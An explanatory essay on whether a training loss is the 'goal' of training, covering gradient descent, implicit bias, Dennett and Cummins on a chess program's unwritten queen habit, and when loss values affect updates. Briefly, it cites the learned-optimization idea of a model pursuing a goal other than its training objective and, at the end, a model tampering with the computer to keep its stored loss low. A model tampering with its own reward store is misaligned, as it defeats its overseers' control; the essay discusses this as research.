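# Is the stated loss the goal of training? Computed losses, implicit biases and natural selection compared

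## What a training run computes and what it would mean for it to have a goal

Training is the stage of machine learning in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's outputs match a set of examples. The program scores each attempt with a formula called the loss function. Engineers usually describe the whole procedure as minimising the loss, which makes it easy to call the loss the goal of training.

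Treating the loss as the goal of training is less safe than it looks, because training also favours some models over others for reasons that are not in the loss function. Researchers find these biases only by studying the training procedure from outside. Natural selection raises a similar puzzle, because it often seems to maximise reproductive success although nothing in nature computes it.

### The training loop

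A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given the pixels of a photograph, the formula might produce ten scores, one for each of ten types of clothing. The parameters start out random, so the first scores are little better than random.

PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, the official tutorial of a widely used software library, contains a small complete case. The network has about 670,000 parameters, and the data are 60,000 small pictures of clothing with their correct labels. Training repeats one cycle:

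1. The program takes a batch of 64 pictures.
2. It runs them through the network and collects the scores. This is the forward pass.
3. The loss function compares the scores with the correct labels and returns a single number, the loss value. Lower is better.
4. The program computes the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved a little.
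5. An update rule turns the gradient into a small change to every parameter.

Then the program fetches the next 64 pictures. One pass through the data takes 938 of these cycles.

The loss function in the tutorial is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, averaged over the batch. A network that gives all ten types equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and the loss in the tutorial's run started almost exactly there. After ten passes it was about 0.77. On a separate set of test pictures, the network chose the right label 43.1% of the time after one pass and 70.3% after ten.

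Language models learn through the same loop. Karpathy's *microgpt* implements all of it in 200 lines of code, training a model with 4,192 parameters to predict the next letter in a list of 32,000 names. Over 1,000 steps, the loss falls from about 3.3, the score for guessing at random among 27 symbols, to about 2.37. Karpathy describes everything that larger systems add as "just efficiency."

Karpathy also gives a gradient small enough to check by hand. Let L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, so that L = 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004, and raising b by the same amount raises L by 0.002. The gradient is therefore (4, 2). The simplest update rule, gradient descent, moves each parameter against its slope:

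θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, a drops from 2 to 1.6 and b from 3 to 2.8, and L falls from 8 to 6.08. The clothing network uses the same rule with η = 0.001, but it estimates the full-data gradient from batches of 64 pictures, so engineers call this version stochastic gradient descent. *microgpt* uses Adam, a more elaborate rule that keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares.

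The word "objective" can mean two things that sometimes differ. The stated objective is what the designers say they are minimising or maximising, and the coded objective is the expression that the program differentiates. In the clothing example, the two are nearly the same. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, designers usually state the objective as the expected reward, but the program differentiates a different expression that they built to have a usable gradient.

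### Preferences inside and outside the loss

Suppose a café bill for one tea and two cakes comes to £5, and a model with two parameters has to work out the prices. A natural loss is half the squared error, ½(tea + 2 × cake − 5)². This loss is zero for tea at £1 and cakes at £2, for tea at £3 and cakes at £1, and for tea at £5 and free cakes.

A designer can settle the matter with an explicit regularizer, a penalty written into the coded objective. The standard choice, the ridge penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters, here ½(tea² + cake²). The best prices are now about £0.83 and £1.67, which give a bill of £4.17. The penalty has made the prices smaller and the model somewhat less accurate, and anyone who reads the code can see why.

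Now delete the penalty and run gradient descent with both prices starting at zero. The slope for the cake price is always twice the slope for the tea price, because the bill lists two cakes. Every step therefore moves the cake price twice as far, and the pair travels along a straight line until the bill balances, at £1 and £2. Of all the prices that fit the bill, these have the smallest sum of squares: 5, against 10 for the pair (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). The program has ended up with small numbers and no line of its code asks for them. (The example comes from Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, with the total raised from 1 to 5.)

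This is an implicit bias, a systematic preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure and does not appear in any term of the loss. Zhao traces such preferences to the algorithm, the starting values, the path of training and how the designer parameterized the model. They matter most when the loss does least to narrow down the solutions. The clothing network has eleven times as many parameters as training pictures, and such networks can often fit their data perfectly in many ways, some of which work much better than others on new data.

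Some researchers use "implicit bias" favourably. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) introduces it as the tendency of gradient descent to reach solutions that do well on new data without any explicit penalty. Zhao cautions that the term doesn't guarantee such a benefit, since whether a given preference helps depends on the data and the model. In the café example, nothing about £1 and £2 makes them more likely to be the true prices.

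The loss is in the code, and the program computes its gradient at every step, whereas the pull towards small prices appears nowhere in the code and took some geometry to find. One reason to call the loss the goal of the process and the pull a side effect is that without the loss there would be no gradient and no training. A reason for doubt is that the loss alone does not determine what comes out, so someone who knew only the loss function could not have predicted the price of the tea.

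### The process, the model and the people

A goal might belong to the people who run the training, to the training process, or to the model it produces. People arguing about AI often switch from one to another.

The people training the network in the clothing example presumably want it to label new pictures correctly. The training process uses cross-entropy on the training pictures. The finished network may have no goal at all. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out that training optimises image classifiers to make few errors, but the classifiers themselves are not, in general, optimising anything.

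Some trained models might have goals. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a program to navigate mazes by rewarding it for reaching a door, when every door in the training mazes is red. The program could learn to seek either doors or red things, and it would earn the same rewards in training. Only a maze with blue doors and some other red object would reveal the difference. Because a training process can reward one thing while the model it produces pursues another, we can't infer much about a trained model's goals from a claim about the goal of training.

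Hubinger and colleagues call the goal of the training process the base objective, and define it as whatever criterion the learning algorithm uses to select between possible systems. They take this to be the loss function or, in reinforcement learning, the expected reward, but their wording could cover more. In the café example, the loss rules out prices that don't give the right total, and the starting point and update rule determine which of the remaining prices training reaches. The question is whether the starting point and update rule also count as a criterion that the algorithm "uses".

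### Five tests for a goal

There is no agreed definition of having a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven earlier characterisations of an agent before proposing its own. Five tests cover most of what people mean when they say a process has a goal.

A rule guides a process if it helps cause what the process does. It merely fits the process if it describes the behaviour correctly without helping to cause it. The philosopher W. V. Quine drew this distinction for rules of grammar, which speakers can obey without ever having consulted them. For the bottle cap that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, the rule "keep the water in" fits everything the cap does, but it guided only the cap's designer. The share of correct labels in the clothing run is a less obvious example. It rises steadily, and the program computes it after every pass, but in a separate routine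 with gradients switched off, so it does not change any parameters.

The representation test requires a process to contain something that represents its goal. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search for whatever scores well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system", a definition that depends on internal structure regardless of behaviour. Learning algorithms qualify, with the loss as the objective. The search requirement matters because the code also contains quantities that the algorithm doesn't search to improve, such as the share of examples labelled correctly. An implicit bias fails the test, as would a chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early if no instruction mentions it.

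The return test, which comes from engineering, checks whether a process comes back after being knocked off course. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow developed the idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), after Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device meant to forecast the position of enemy aircraft (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). They counted behaviour as purposeful in the strict sense when the remaining error feeds back to control the next movement. A target-seeking torpedo meets this standard, but a clock does not, because its orderly motion heads for no final state. A machine can meet the standard and still fail, as when one steering towards a moving light overcorrects, swings ever more widely and misses.

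In the café model, the return test gives different results for a loss and an implicit bias. If we move the finished prices from (1, 2) to (4, 0) and resume gradient descent, the program ends at £4.20 for tea and £0.40 for a cake. The bill balances again, so the process has returned to zero loss, but not to the smallest prices. With the ridge penalty in the code, it would have returned to £0.83 for tea and £1.67 for a cake from any starting point.

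The intervention test is to change the supposed goal and check that the result changes to match. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on a similar idea: agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different consequences. Their example is a mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually on the right. If someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse has a chance to find out, it goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe will not adjust if someone widens the pipe. The loss passes the intervention test, since if the café total is changed to £10, training from zero finds £2 and £4. An implicit bias is harder to test because no line of code specifies it. An experimenter has to alter the starting values or the update rule, and needs a theory of the bias to know what result to expect.

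The answer can also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but is one when considered together with the process that created it. Likewise, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the trained model once its parameters are frozen.

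The prediction test asks whether attributing the goal helps an observer predict what will happen, regardless of mechanism. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which calls the method the intentional stance. The observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, the observer can predict that a chess computer will not take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. A lectern also behaves exactly like an agent that wants to stay where it is, but Dennett excludes it because attributing that desire yields no prediction we did not already have. He also allows that two rival interpretations of the same system may be about equally good.

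By this standard, it is useful to treat lowering the loss as the goal. From the fact that training will lower the loss, we can predict a good deal about the clothing run without looking at any of the 670,000 parameters. For the café bill, the same fact lets us predict only the total, whereas the unwritten preference for small numbers lets us predict both prices. If prediction is what matters, an implicit bias has as good a claim as the loss to be part of the goal. A stricter test would rule out both. Jonathan Bennett's reply to Dennett, *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a unity condition, under which it is worth saying that an animal seeks food because the animal does so in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. Gradient descent is a poor candidate under this condition because one line of arithmetic covers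 every step it takes.

The tests can disagree. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it has the right internal structure, however it behaves. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that the stance can predict and explain, "whatever its innards". Nobody has to choose between these views when a process has a written objective and reliably achieves it. The choice matters when the tests give different answers, such as for a regularity that nobody coded but that training restores after every disturbance, or a quantity that the program computes at each step but that explains little of the result.

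## A chess program that brings its queen out early with no such instruction

Decades before anyone studied the implicit biases of neural networks, philosophers were arguing about regularities that nobody had coded. Dennett supplied the standard example in a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. Fodor held that to believe something is to have a sentence with that meaning stored in the mind, where it plays a certain role. Dennett replied by quoting the designer of a chess program, who had complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early".

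The designer's remark was useful to anyone playing the rival program. The queen is the most powerful piece, so a player who brings it out in the first few moves has to keep moving it away from less valuable pieces, which the opponent develops while attacking it. The designer said that one could count on chasing that queen around the board. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Dennett's passage in full. Dennett says there that the program contained many levels of explicit representation, but nothing that meant "I should get my queen out early".

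Dennett didn't name the program, so we can't look up why it brought its queen out early. But a real program of the period had the same fault. Stone (1980), in *An Upgrade for KIM MICROCHESS 1.0*, describes a chess player that Peter Jennings had fitted into 1.1 kilobytes of memory on a hobbyist's computer. It opened from a stored list of moves, each paired with one expected reply. Once the opponent played something else, the program abandoned the list for good and usually brought its queen out too early. Jennings explained in the manual that a single strategy had to serve the opening, the middle game and the endgame, and Stone thought it suited the middle game best. Stone's own scoring formula, which he based on the original, gives points for having many moves available and for attacking strongly. A queen in the open scores well on both, which probably explains why the program moved it out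 so early.

Stone's remedy was a new list of opening moves, each of which earns bonus points when its turn comes. The moves on his sample list bring out both knights, a bishop and three pawns, and castle the king, but none of them moves the queen. The repaired program should therefore usually leave its queen on its starting square in the opening, again without an instruction to do so.

A programmer can also write the preference into the code, where anyone who reads it can find it. *Penalizing early queen development* (Abildskov, 2021) describes such a penalty in the chess program Loki. If the queen has left its starting square, the program loses 7 points for every knight or bishop still on the back row, so it loses 28 points if the queen moves out before all four. This penalty is the chess equivalent of an explicit regularizer.

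### Where the habit could come from

Dennett's description does not specify why the program brings its queen out early. In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), the philosopher Robert Cummins worked through the possible causes using an imaginary program called CHESS.

Cummins begins with a case he considers boring. Suppose CHESS has a general rule to construct, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece. If those circumstances regularly arise early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the running program will construct the goal "deploy the queen", although its programmer never wrote that goal. The goal is explicit after all, but someone who read only the program text would miss it. Cummins concludes that the representations that matter are those that exist while the program runs.

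The interesting cases involve what he calls inexplicit information, which is in a system and helps to explain what the system does, although no symbol in the system represents it. Such information can be false, as the advice to bring the queen out early usually is.

Some of what a program assumes is implicit in its flow of control, the order in which it does things. If a program for diagnosing faulty circuits always verifies the power supply before it looks at the capacitors, the power supply must be working by the time it reaches them, and the programmer can rely on this without storing it anywhere. Cummins has CHESS examine its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and turn to a more valuable piece only if no less valuable one has an acceptable move. Although this order seems likely to hold the queen back, CHESS reaches the queen much too soon because the programmer wrote the scoring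 routine with the later stages of the game in mind, and it gives a lot of credit for aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the less valuable pieces keep falling short. Moving on to the queen amounts to assuming that no milder move will do, but no symbol records that assumption. The case is invented, but MICROCHESS comes close to it by using a middle-game strategy in the opening.

Other information lies in the environment. Cummins imagines directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns, intersections to count and houses to count. The directions don't give his address, and nobody could deduce it from them. A reader with similar directions to a friend's house couldn't tell whether the two men live in the same place without following both routes, on the ground or on a map. Still, someone who followed the directions to the bus depot could rightly complain. In the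 chess version, CHESS uses mediocre tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents all exploit them in much the same way, until CHESS can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. None of the tactics concerns the queen. Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out early is really the opponent's goal here, although he still counts it as a flaw in the program.

These programs look alike to an opponent, but they would respond differently to changes. Giving less credit for aggression would help the program that works through its pieces in order. It might do nothing for the program with bad tactics, which might never bring its queen out early against weak opponents who don't know how to exploit those tactics. We can use "It thinks it should get its queen out early" to predict the next game against the same sort of player, but we need to know the mechanism to predict what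 happens after a change of opponent or scoring.

### Representing a rule and executing it

Cummins also considers a program that does contain the instruction IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN. He denies that even this program thinks it should get its queen out early.

Cummins argues that a system can have a rule in two ways. A program that diagnoses faulty appliances might have the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in". The rule might be an entry in the program's memory, which the program can look up, or it might be an instruction, in which case the program just checks the plug. Cummins says that a system represents a rule stored in its memory but only executes an instruction.

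The queen rule is an instruction, and CHESS represents it only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, then stretch". CHESS does represent where the pieces stand and how far the game has gone, since it stores these facts, reasons from them and updates them after each move. It cannot use the queen rule as a premise, and it would not revise the rule however many games it lost. The programmer believed that the queen should come out early, but the program brings it out without having that belief.

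Cummins accepts that the rule is stored on the computer's disk and that something must read it, but he points out that the reader is the interpreter, a separate program that carries out instructions written in a programming language. The program text is represented to the interpreter and not to CHESS. If an engineer built the same chess player directly into a circuit, it would play the same chess without any program text to read.

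This answer depends on treating CHESS and its interpreter as two systems. A critic could say that they are one machine, which reads the queen rule before moving the queen. The thermostat that Kenton and colleagues discuss, which counts as an agent only together with its designers, raises the same difficulty about where to draw a system's boundary. The circuit is the stronger part of Cummins's answer because it shows that playing does not require reading the rule.

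Fodor reached a similar verdict on Dennett's program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a thinker must represent a rule explicitly only if consulting the rule is a step in its thinking. Dennett's program consults its representation of the board, and perhaps some rules about how the pieces move, but it never consults a rule about bringing the queen out early, so Fodor's theory never implied that it would contain one. An older version of the entry adds that no computer could represent all its rules explicitly, because some have to be built into the hardware.

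Lewis Smith, who works on interpreting neural networks at Google DeepMind, gives the reason in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). A program could decide how to move a knight by looking up a stored rule, but it would then need a way to apply the rule. If that were another stored rule, it would need a way to apply that one too, so eventually the program has to act without looking anything up. Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If AlphaZero chooses a move because a very deep search favoured it, the reasons for the choice may not be stored anywhere in the system. It is therefore normal for a regularity in a program's behaviour to have no explicit representation, and that doesn't make the regularity unimportant. Smith doubts that an explicit representation matters much for predicting what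 a system will do.

### Fitting and guiding

Cummins's distinction concerns what a system represents, while the distinction between fitting and guiding concerns what causes its behaviour. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different systems of grammar. One system draws on Latin and the other is modern and streamlined, but they allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, though neither guides them.

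The rule "keep the queen at home early on" should fit the play of a program with Abildskov's penalty. Another programmer pointed out to Abildskov that it could equally fit a program without the penalty that searches far enough ahead to find the problems with moving the queen early. Only the program with the penalty has a line of code through which the rule could guide its play.

Even then, the presence of the line doesn't prove that it affects the program's play. Loki typically looked between 10 and 14 half-moves ahead, and Abildskov didn't know whether that was already deep enough to make the penalty redundant. If it was, Loki would apply the rule throughout the opening but would play the same moves without it. Setting the 7 to zero and checking whether the queen moves differently would test this.

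Quine himself used a stricter standard, on which a rule guides behaviour only if "the behaver knows the rule and can state it". That excludes Loki, whatever the penalty does. He was arguing against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thought that speakers follow rules they can't state. Quine objected that if two grammars allow the same sentences, observing which sentences people accept can't show which grammar they are following. He asked what other observable dispositions would show it. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered the criticism, but argues that he did not.

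The dispute is less troublesome for programs, because anyone can delete a line and run the program again. If we drop Quine's extra requirement and ask only whether a rule helps cause the behaviour, "get the queen out early" fits MICROCHESS without guiding it. The rule does guide Cummins's program with the written instruction, assuming the instruction affects its moves, even though that program doesn't represent the rule.

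Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it explicitly represents an objective. They include planning algorithms, so a chess program that searches through moves for the highest score should qualify, with its scoring formula as the objective. If the search leads the program to bring its queen out early, that behaviour is not part of the objective. It belongs at most to what they call the behavioural objective, the one an observer would infer from the system's behaviour alone. They concede that even a brick arguably has a behavioural objective, the trivial one of behaving like a brick.

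### The loss as an executed rule

An implicit bias closely resembles the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early. In Cummins's terms, the café program's unwritten bias toward small prices comes partly from the procedure, which starts from zero and follows the slope, and partly from the environment, because the bill sets the slope's direction. Someone who had the code but not the bill couldn't work out the final prices of £1 and £2, just as someone who had only a list of left and right turns couldn't work out where Cummins's house is.

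Unlike the tendency to bring the queen out early, the loss is written explicitly in the code. So was the queen rule that CHESS executed without believing. Programmers usually write training code in Python, which computers run through an interpreter, so Cummins's point about who reads the text applies almost unchanged. The interpreter reads the definition of the loss function. The training process itself holds parameters, examples, scores and gradients in memory, but it never reasons from the premise that the loss should be low, and no evidence could lead it to adopt a different loss. By the standard Cummins applied to CHESS, training executes the loss function without representing it as a goal.

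To calculate a gradient, PyTorch records the operations that produced the loss value and then works backwards through the record. Because training uses this record as it runs, the record is a better candidate than the program text for a representation of the loss function. However, it covers only one batch, and nothing in it marks a low loss as better than a high one.

The preference for lower loss comes from the update rule, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the parameters. If a programmer changed the minus sign to a plus, training would increase the same loss function. Even a perfect representation of the loss would therefore be only a measurement, and it becomes something like an aim only when the program runs updates that subtract the gradient.

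Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, so they presumably mean something weaker by "explicit representation" than Cummins does. Perhaps the system only needs to contain a distinct piece of code that computes the objective. In that case, the loss is explicitly represented and the pull towards small prices isn't. Neither meets Cummins's stricter standard, so under that standard representation can't be what distinguishes the loss from the pull.

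A better defence of the loss is that a rule still guides the system that executes it, and guiding may be enough for a goal. Cummins's own argument helps this defence. He holds that the rules a system executes are basic to explaining its behaviour, because the information a system has can affect what it does only through them. The appliance program could store the fact that unplugged machines don't start, but it would never check a plug unless an instruction used that fact. If we refused to count anything a system merely executes as a goal, we would be ignoring the part of the system that makes it act.

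The loss also differs from the rubber band's rule because it is a separate piece of text, and replacing that text changes what training produces. No part of a rubber band corresponds to the words "if pulled, then stretch", so an engineer has nothing to edit. Similarly, the café code has no line that tells the program to prefer small prices, so nobody can delete one. On this view, the loss guides training, while the implicit bias merely fits what training does, even if neither is a represented goal.

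But training also executes instructions other than the loss. The line that sets both prices to zero is part of the café code, just as the loss is, and editing it also changes the result. If the tea price starts at £3 and the cake price at zero, training ends with tea at £3.40 and cake at £0.80. The lines that produce the preference for small prices therefore guide training, even though "prefer small prices" itself does not, just as the points for mobility and attack probably helped to bring out the queen in MICROCHESS.

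Nobody would call a starting value of zero the goal of training, so guiding training isn't enough to make something its goal. If the loss has a special claim, it must come from how the loss guides training. The program uses the loss at every step and the starting values only once, which might be the relevant difference. But the program also uses the update rule at every step, and that rule is partly responsible for the small values.

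## One training step: what the loss does and what its value does not do

A training program uses its loss function at every step, but it usually doesn't use the number that the function returns. In the most common kind of training, the program could discard that number and every parameter would still change in the same way. People who watch a training run see the number fall, so they naturally but mistakenly suppose that the program reads it and tries to lower it.

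Suppose a network sorts pictures into three classes. For one picture it gives the classes scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the second class is correct. The program turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41.

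The gradient is easier to find if we write the loss in terms of the scores z₁, z₂ and z₃:

L = ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃) − z₂

Raising any score raises the logarithm at a rate equal to that class's probability. Raising z₂ also lowers the loss at a rate of 1, because the formula subtracts z₂. The gradient on the scores is therefore

(0.665, 0.245, 0.090) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.665, −0.755, 0.090)

This is the probabilities minus the correct answer, and the calculation never uses the loss value, 1.41. The program then works back through the network to find the slope for each parameter. If the scores were themselves the parameters and the learning rate were 1, the step would change them to 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09. The probability of the correct class would rise from 0.245 to 0.551, and the loss would fall to 0.60.

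Nobody could work out this update from the loss value alone. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 would also give a loss of 1.41, but the gradient would be (0.090, −0.755, 0.665), so the step would lower the third class's score the most, instead of the first's. Part of the information, the probability 0.245, can be recovered from the loss, but the program doesn't need to do this because it already has the probability.

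### Where the gradient comes from

In automatic differentiation, PyTorch works backwards through its record of operations and multiplies their known slopes together. The backward pass starts with the slope of the loss with respect to itself, which is 1 whether the loss is 1.41 or a million.

In the example, the next operation back is the logarithm. The slope of −ln p at p = 0.245 is −1/0.245, or −4.09. Before the logarithm comes softmax. The slopes of the correct class's probability with respect to the three scores are −0.163, 0.185 and −0.022, and multiplying these by −4.09 gives (0.665, −0.755, 0.090) again. These calculations use intermediate results such as 0.245, but not the final result. The program must therefore save the intermediate results until the backward pass is over, as *A Brief Introduction to Automatic Differentiation for Machine Learning* (2021) explains.

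Adding a constant to the loss therefore doesn't change the update, even though adding 100 would make the program report a loss of 101.41. Multiplying the loss by ten makes each step ten times as long under plain gradient descent. Adam mostly cancels this effect because it divides by a running average of the size of recent gradients.

Whether a training step uses the loss value depends on how the program finds its slopes and on the loss function. Karpathy's hand check nudged each parameter in turn and found the slope by subtracting one loss value from another. A program could train the clothing network that way, but it would have to recalculate the loss about 670,000 times per step. Some loss functions have a slope that depends on their own value. Perplexity, a common measure for language models, is e to the power of the cross-entropy, or 4.09 in the example. A program that minimised perplexity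 would multiply the usual gradient by 4.09, a number it could take from the forward pass.

### Gradients without the loss value

Engineers who write code for language models have reason to look closely at which numbers a training step needs, because storing unneeded ones wastes memory. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary that may contain 256,000 tokens. Storing a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text takes a lot of memory, so engineers have written "fused" code, which combines several operations to avoid storing all the intermediate results.

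*Liger Kernel* (Hsu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a LinkedIn library that computes the gradient on the scores during the forward pass. Once it has the probabilities, the library subtracts the correct answer from them to get the gradient, then writes the gradient over the scores. It still computes the loss value alongside the gradient.

A method from Apple, described in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024), saves even more memory, reducing the amount needed to compute one model's loss from 24 gigabytes to 1 megabyte. The program recomputes the scores in small blocks during the backward pass. To turn them into probabilities, it saves one number for each position, the logarithm of the sum of the powers. In the three-class example this number is 2.41, and the program would recover the first probability as e^(2 − 2.41), or 0.665. The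 saved number would be 2.41 whichever class was correct, whereas the loss is 2.41 minus the correct class's score. The backward pass doesn't need the loss. *Cut Binary Cross Entropy* (2026) applies a similar method to recommendation systems. Its program keeps the inputs to the last layer and the identities of the correct items, and rebuilds the gradient from them.

The clearest case of training that doesn't use the loss value is a program that trains image classifiers using only integer arithmetic. In *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri (2026) list the probabilities, the loss value and the gradient as the three outputs of the program's final stage. The gradient starts the backward pass, while the loss value is "used only for logging". If a programmer deleted the calculation of the loss value, the network would learn just as well,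 but there would be no loss curve.

### An update rule that came before its loss

The perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, shows that a program can do without the loss function too. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. If the answer is right, the weights stay the same. If the machine wrongly answers no, it adds each input to its weight, and if it wrongly answers yes, it subtracts each input from its weight.

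Suppose the weights are (1, −1), the inputs are (1, 2) and the right answer is yes. The total is −1, so the machine answers no. It adds the inputs to the weights, which become (2, 1), and the same inputs now give a total of 4.

This rule contains no loss. Later writers found a loss that fits it, which is zero for a right answer and the distance of the total from zero for a wrong one. Gradient descent on this loss, with a learning rate of 1, makes the same changes as Rosenblatt's rule. In the example the loss is 1. If the weights had been (10, −10), the total would have been −10 and the loss 10, but the machine would still have added (1, 2) to them.

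A programmer could write out the perceptron rule directly or use PyTorch to differentiate the loss. The two programs would make the same updates, except perhaps when the total is exactly zero, but only the second would compute them from the loss. Similarly, Quine's schoolboys spoke the same English after learning from different grammars.

The loss would also be a strange goal. If every weight is zero, every total is zero, so the loss is as low as it can be, even though the machine can't be used to distinguish any input from another. Many versions of the perceptron start from these weights and treat a total of zero as a mistake, so their first update moves them away from weights that already minimize the loss.

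### What "the loss drives training" could mean

Someone who says the loss drives training could mean that the loss function determines the update, that the program computes the loss value, or that the loss value causes the update.

For fixed parameters, batch and update rule, the loss function determines the update. It does so only through its gradient, so many different functions would produce the same update. For example, cross-entropy and cross-entropy plus 100 have the same gradient, so no one could tell from the updates which one the programmer had written.

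The program usually computes the loss value. In ordinary PyTorch code, this calculation contributes to the update because PyTorch records the operations as it performs them, and the backward pass uses that record to compute the gradient. The resulting loss value doesn't affect the gradient. If a programmer replaced 1.41 with zero just before the backward pass, leaving the record intact, the gradient would be the same.

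For cross-entropy, the scores and the correct answer determine both the loss value and the update. The value does not cause the update, just as a thermometer's reading does not melt an ice cube in the same warm room.

The program therefore doesn't check its score and try to improve it, but the loss function could still be a goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow required only that the remaining error feed back to control the next movement, and in the three-class example it does. The error is the list (0.665, −0.755, 0.090), the difference between each probability and its target, and it shrinks towards zero as the answer improves. Steering a torpedo likewise requires the direction of the error, which a single number for its performance wouldn't give.

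### The loss value outside the step

Loss values do affect training in other ways. Many programs use early stopping, which ends training once the loss on a separate set of examples stops improving. Some learning-rate schedulers reduce the step size when the loss stops falling. When the loss spikes, engineers may resume training from a copy of the model saved earlier, perhaps skipping the batches that preceded the spike.

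People also change their code because of what they see in loss curves. When Hsu and colleagues used one of their new components in production, the loss differed significantly from what it should have been. They traced the problem to a gradient that was not stored in memory in the order their code expected. Wijmans and colleagues had saved time by skipping parts of the gradient too small to register at the precision they were using. This did no harm when they fine-tuned models, but in pretraining it worsened perplexity on separate test text, because tokens that seldom or never appeared in the training text got no gradient. They restored the missing parts and summed the results more precisely, and the curves then matched those of standard code.

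The reply is correct, so the loss value can have no effect within each step and still influence the finished model. The amount of influence varies by project. Shalby and colleagues calculated the learning rate for every step before training began, so their scheduler did not use the loss.

However, the value has this influence only as part of a larger system that includes the stopping rule, the scheduler or the engineers. Kenton and colleagues raised the same question of boundaries about the thermostat and its designers. Other numbers can have this influence too. If an engineer stopped the clothing run when the share of correct labels stopped rising, that share would affect the outcome even though the program never computes its gradient. If influence from outside the step were enough to make a quantity the goal of training, the goal would depend on which quantity the engineers chose to monitor.

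### Physical and mathematical loss

The word "loss" is ambiguous in another way. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, separates four uses of it in *four usages of loss in ai*. Physical loss is the set of calculations a computer performs during training. Mathematical loss is the idealised function that people prove theorems about. In the third use, people say that a loss function represents a goal, and in the fourth, that a trained model wants to minimise its loss.

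Physical and mathematical loss can differ enough to matter. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) concerns networks that learn to match the probabilities of a teacher network. When the two networks nearly agree, the gradient is the difference between almost equal numbers, and rounding can make it badly wrong. In one example, standard code made one entry of the gradient nearly three times too small and gave another the wrong sign. The suggested fix calculates the difference more accurately and passes it to the program through an extra loss term whose value is always zero. The program therefore reports the ordinary loss but uses the more accurate gradient.

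Rounding can also affect how well a model performs. Shalby and colleagues round numbers up or down at random, so that very small updates sometimes take effect instead of always being lost. With the same loss function, their model correctly classified 94.7% of a standard set of small photographs using random rounding and 89.3% using fixed rounding.

If the goal of training is the mathematical loss, a program whose gradient has the wrong sign is failing at that goal. It is hard to see how rounding could ever count as a mistake if the goal is the physical loss, and it is unclear what that loss is when the computed value and the computed gradient disagree. People who call the loss a goal presumably want mistakes to be possible, so they must mean the mathematical loss, which exists in the designers' minds and papers and only approximately in the machine.

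Turner would keep both of these uses, but he would stop saying that a loss function represents a goal. He asks what anyone should expect to observe when told that a loss function is "aligned with" writing good novels. It might mean that a model can get a low loss only by actually writing a good novel, that low loss and good novels go together in some idealised version of the problem, or that training with this loss produces a model that readily writes good novels. The first could be true and the last false if training never found a model that wrote even one good novel. Turner would rather designers say how they want the model to think and why they expect a particular loss to produce that thinking.

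He is also wary of the claim that a model wants to minimise its loss. A model could care about keeping a low number where the computer stores the loss, or about making accurate predictions. Only the first model would have a reason to tamper with the computer.

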